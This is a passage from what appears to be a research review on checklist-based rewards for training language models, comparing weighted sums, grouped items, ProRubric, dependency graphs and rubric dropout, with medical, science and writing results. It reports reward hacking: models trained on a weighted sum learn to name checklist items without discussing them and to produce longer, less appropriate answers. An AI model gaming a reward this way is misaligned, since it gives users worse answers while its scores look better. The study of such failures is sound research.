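| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations |
| Examination and tests | 36 | Leaving out scans of both painful areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Using unexplained jargon |

The groups' points still add up, so an answer that failed only the emergency group would score 174/233, or 0.75.

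The example of the man with pressure in his chest shows how much the grouping matters. Answer A tells him to call an ambulance (weight 5) and meets 4 of the 10 minor items (weight 1 each). Answer B meets all 10 minor items but doesn't tell him to call an ambulance.

| Grouping | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 9/15 = 0.60 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Ambulance with the 4 minor items A meets; two groups of 3 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
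| Ambulance with 2 minor items A meets; two groups of 4 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Ambulance with 3 minor items A meets and 1 it misses; two groups of 3 | 0 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Everything in one group | 0 | 0 |

Even when A completes the group that contains the ambulance advice, B can score higher by completing all the other groups, as in the third row. A is certain to win only if the ambulance group carries more than half of the total weight. If A misses one minor item in that group, it also loses the credit for the ambulance advice. Failure clauses can be more effective here than grouping. If an answer that delays urgent care fails every group, B scores 0 however the items are arranged.

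### What each rule pays for

Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical questions and measured how much the reward changed under each of four rules, in points out of 100. For the overall rating, the judge read the unchanged checklist and rated the whole answer from 1 to 10.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same items, grouped | Same items, one overall rating | ProRubric |
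|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name something from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Rewording moved every reward by about a point, so differences of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming something specific raised the reward a lot and dropping the key advice barely lowered it, so an answer that did both would score higher than one that did neither. Grouping the same items removed the gain from naming something specific. The needless test lowered the reward substantially only under ProRubric and the overall rating.

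None of the rules lowered the score much when the most important advice was deleted. With grouping, this may be because many of the original answers had already failed the relevant group and so had no credit in it to lose.

### Results after training

The researchers trained models with each of these rules and several variations, using three runs for each.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
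|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with most failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
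| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the unchanged items recovered 32% of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric and the overall rating each recovered about 38%, and coverage rose in all three cases. Shortening the answers or changing the weights recovered almost nothing.

Partial credit did about as well as strict all-or-nothing credit, so the strictness doesn't seem to be what helped. The researchers conclude only that the better rules avoid scoring each item alone and adding up the results. Putting all the items in one group also made learning harder. About two-thirds of the time, all eight of the model's answers to a prompt got the same reward, so the rewards didn't show which was better.

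The larger Qwen3-8B gave similar results. Its appropriateness score fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 after training on the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric, and 47.6 with the overall rating. When GPT-5.6-luna judged the smaller models, it also scored all three alternatives above the weighted sum, but scored simple grouping (22.4) slightly higher than ProRubric (20.3). The advantage of rewriting the groups is therefore uncertain in medicine.

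It is also unclear whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's. When judging without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answer in 67% of the pairs on which it had a clear preference, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

Two other changes to the training helped more, one of which was a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5, while the weighted sum reached only 27.9 and 27.7 respectively. With a strong penalty, both models stayed close to the untrained one, and ProRubric's lead shrank to 4.3 points, below the 5-point target the researchers had set in advance.

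The other was to have the model imitate ready-made answers, each of which had the best checklist score out of six attempts. Appropriateness then rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric, but the model lost 5 to 6 points on each of two multiple-choice tests, one in medicine and one in science. Appropriateness may have risen simply because the ready-made answers were good, but the result suggests that using a checklist score to choose among a few answers does less harm than training a model for hundreds of steps to raise that score.

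### Why writing improved

The researchers also trained models for science, conversation and writing. To compare the fields, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged answers to 200 prompts in each field on the same four questions: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Field | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
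|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Conversation | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The researchers attribute much of this pattern to how answers earn credit on the checklists. In medicine, naming something without discussing it earned 32% as much credit as adding real but unrequested material. The figure was 13% in conversation, and naming earned no detectable credit in science or writing. A science item may require the answer to derive a quantity, and a model can't meet that requirement just by mentioning the quantity. The science model therefore had to add real content, but much of it was more than the user needed.

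Combining the science items differently, by grouping them or giving one overall rating, recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The wording of these items seems to matter more than how they are combined, although rewriting them one by one without grouping also recovered little.

The rise in writing is harder to explain. The writing checklists rewarded unrequested material almost as much as the medical ones did, and adding such material made the untrained model's answers fail the question about useful content more often than in any other field. We would therefore expect a fall if the researchers' explanation were right. They suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of attaching it at the end, but they haven't shown this. The checklists also differ between fields. Science lists average 7.5 items and include negative weights, while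 the others average 27 to 32, all with positive weights.

A lower score on these four questions doesn't always mean a worse answer overall. When comparing conversational replies without a checklist, both judges preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90% of its clear decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more credit for completeness than GPT-5.6-luna did.

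Grouping items can also discourage complete answers when a reader wants them. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about research literature, ProRubric scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the weighted sum. ProRubric's answers summarised the main methods but sometimes left out unusual ones that the other model listed.

### Reducing credit when a prerequisite fails

ProRubric treats all the items in a group alike. Lv and colleagues instead build a graph for each checklist that shows which items depend on which. A judge first estimates the probability $p_i$ that item $i$ is true of the answer. The method then lowers this probability if the items it depends on are doubtful:

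$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

The product covers every item $j$ that item $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that remains if item $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when item $i$ applies only if item $j$ is true. The final score is a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the judge assigns a 90% probability that an answer uses evidence well but only a 30% probability that its facts are right. An ordinary weighted sum gives the evidence item 0.9 of its weight. If correct facts are a strong prerequisite, so that the item keeps only 20% of its credit when they are wrong, it gets $0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) \approx 0.40$ of its weight. Penalties shrink in the same way, so an answer that gives no medical advice loses little for omitting a medical caveat.

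Lv and colleagues trained two small models with this rule, with a weighted sum, and with hard gating, which removes all of an item's credit if its prerequisite fails. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Rule | HealthBench (500 conversations) | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Graph with partial credit | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

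The order was the same on all three benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a stricter rule is not always better than a sum. Lv and colleagues argue that hard gating is fragile because judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict can remove the credit for every item that depends on it. All-or-nothing groups could have the same problem if a program multiplied separate verdicts. If a judge recognised each met item 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, an answer that met all eight items in a group would get credit for the group only 43% of the time. ProRubric avoids this multiplication by asking the judge for one verdict per group.

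The graph also removed 96.5% of the credit that a weighted sum gave despite a failed condition, though the method is largely designed to do this. The benchmark results are more informative, but all three benchmarks use checklists, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers overall. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, coverage rose even as appropriateness fell sharply.

### Changing the items at every step

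*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the weighted sum but randomly left out about 30% or 50% of the items at each training step. It scored all the answers to a prompt on the same shortened list, so their scores remained comparable. The aim was to stop a model from relying on a phrase or format that satisfied the same item every time.

When no checklist items were dropped during training, an 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, kept rising, but its score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Over the last third of training, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the items dropped. In science, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Both judges scored the answers against checklists, so the experiment mainly concerns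 credit for items that an answer doesn't really meet, and provides little evidence about qualities that the checklists omit.

### Grading without training

A rule that works badly as a training reward may still be good enough for grading finished answers, because the model isn't learning to exploit it. But in a test at the research organisation RAND, adding up separate verdicts often did worse than giving one overall score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with expert grades on four sets of answers. In one method, the judge read the full grading guide and gave a single score. In another, a program combined scores on smaller criteria. In a third, used for answers that already had a list of required points, the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each point in a separate call, and the verdicts were added up.

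The table shows the average error as a share of the grading scale, with the single reading first, so lower is better.

| Judge | Responses to harmful requests: one reading / smaller criteria | School essays: one reading / smaller criteria | Biology answers: one reading / separate points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.120 / 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.131 / 0.146 |
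| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.152 / 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.175 / 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.263 / 0.155 |

A single reading beat the smaller criteria in all ten comparisons. On the 48 biology answers, separate points helped the three smaller models but not the two larger ones, though with so few answers most of the differences could be due to chance. On the fourth set, in which AI agents tried to order DNA, a single reading had the lower error for all five judges.

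The comparison with smaller criteria doesn't isolate the effect of adding, because a model had rewritten the grading guides to produce those criteria, and Dev and colleagues fitted the weights to 85 artificial examples that may not have resembled the real answers. The target grades may also have favoured a single overall reading, since experts graded the essays as wholes and the people grading responses to harmful requests each decided whether the model had complied. The biology comparison is closer to a fair test because the experts used the same lists of points as the judges. None of the judges was a reasoning model, and all are now old.

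*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), the American law exam study that Nagl describes, compared ways of using the same marking scheme. It used exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from highly ranked law schools. Scoring each element separately didn't bring GPT-5's grades any closer to the professors', and according to Nagl, neither did using the scheme to compare answers in pairs. GPT-5 agreed most with the professors when it was given the most detailed scheme, but asking it for the most detailed output didn't produce the highest agreement. The finding is tentative because the study used only four exams, but it suggests that a detailed list can be useful even if nobody adds up its items.

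These figures measure agreement with one professor, whose own grade may be wrong. Eric Posner, a co-author of the study, argues in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that most exams have a range of reasonable grades. The article also notes that a detailed scheme limits the grader's judgement when a student gives a creative or unexpected answer. A single reading doesn't remove that limit if the grader still follows the scheme closely.

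### Missing items or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests both explanations in one comparison. It uses the added item, on whether an answer was direct, in scope and suited to the person asking, with both the weighted sum and the overall rating. The table shows how appropriate the resulting answers were.

| Training reward | Original checklist | With the added item |
|---|---|---|
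| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The new item added 7 to 8 points, and replacing the weighted sum added 10 to 11. Together they added 18.1 points, or 64% of the drop caused by training on the weighted sum. This is nearly the total of the two individual gains, so the missing item and the weighted sum seem to be largely separate problems.

The split between them is less certain than it looks in the table. The added item covers almost the same things as the consensus items, so the model was partly trained on what it was tested on. Using an overall rating also changes more than the arithmetic, because a judge who rates a whole answer can respond to faults that aren't on the checklist. For example, the judge penalised needless tests, although no item forbade them. Some of the gain from replacing the sum may therefore come from the judge noticing faults that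 the checklist omits. Simple grouping gives the judge less scope to do this, but the judge still had to give a new verdict on each group. Lv and colleagues changed only the calculation applied to the item scores, which is the cleanest test of combination, but they measured the result only with checklists.

Compensation between groups also can't explain the whole loss. When ProRubric put every item in one group, appropriateness still fell from 54.1 to 36.9, even though an answer could not make up lost points in another group.
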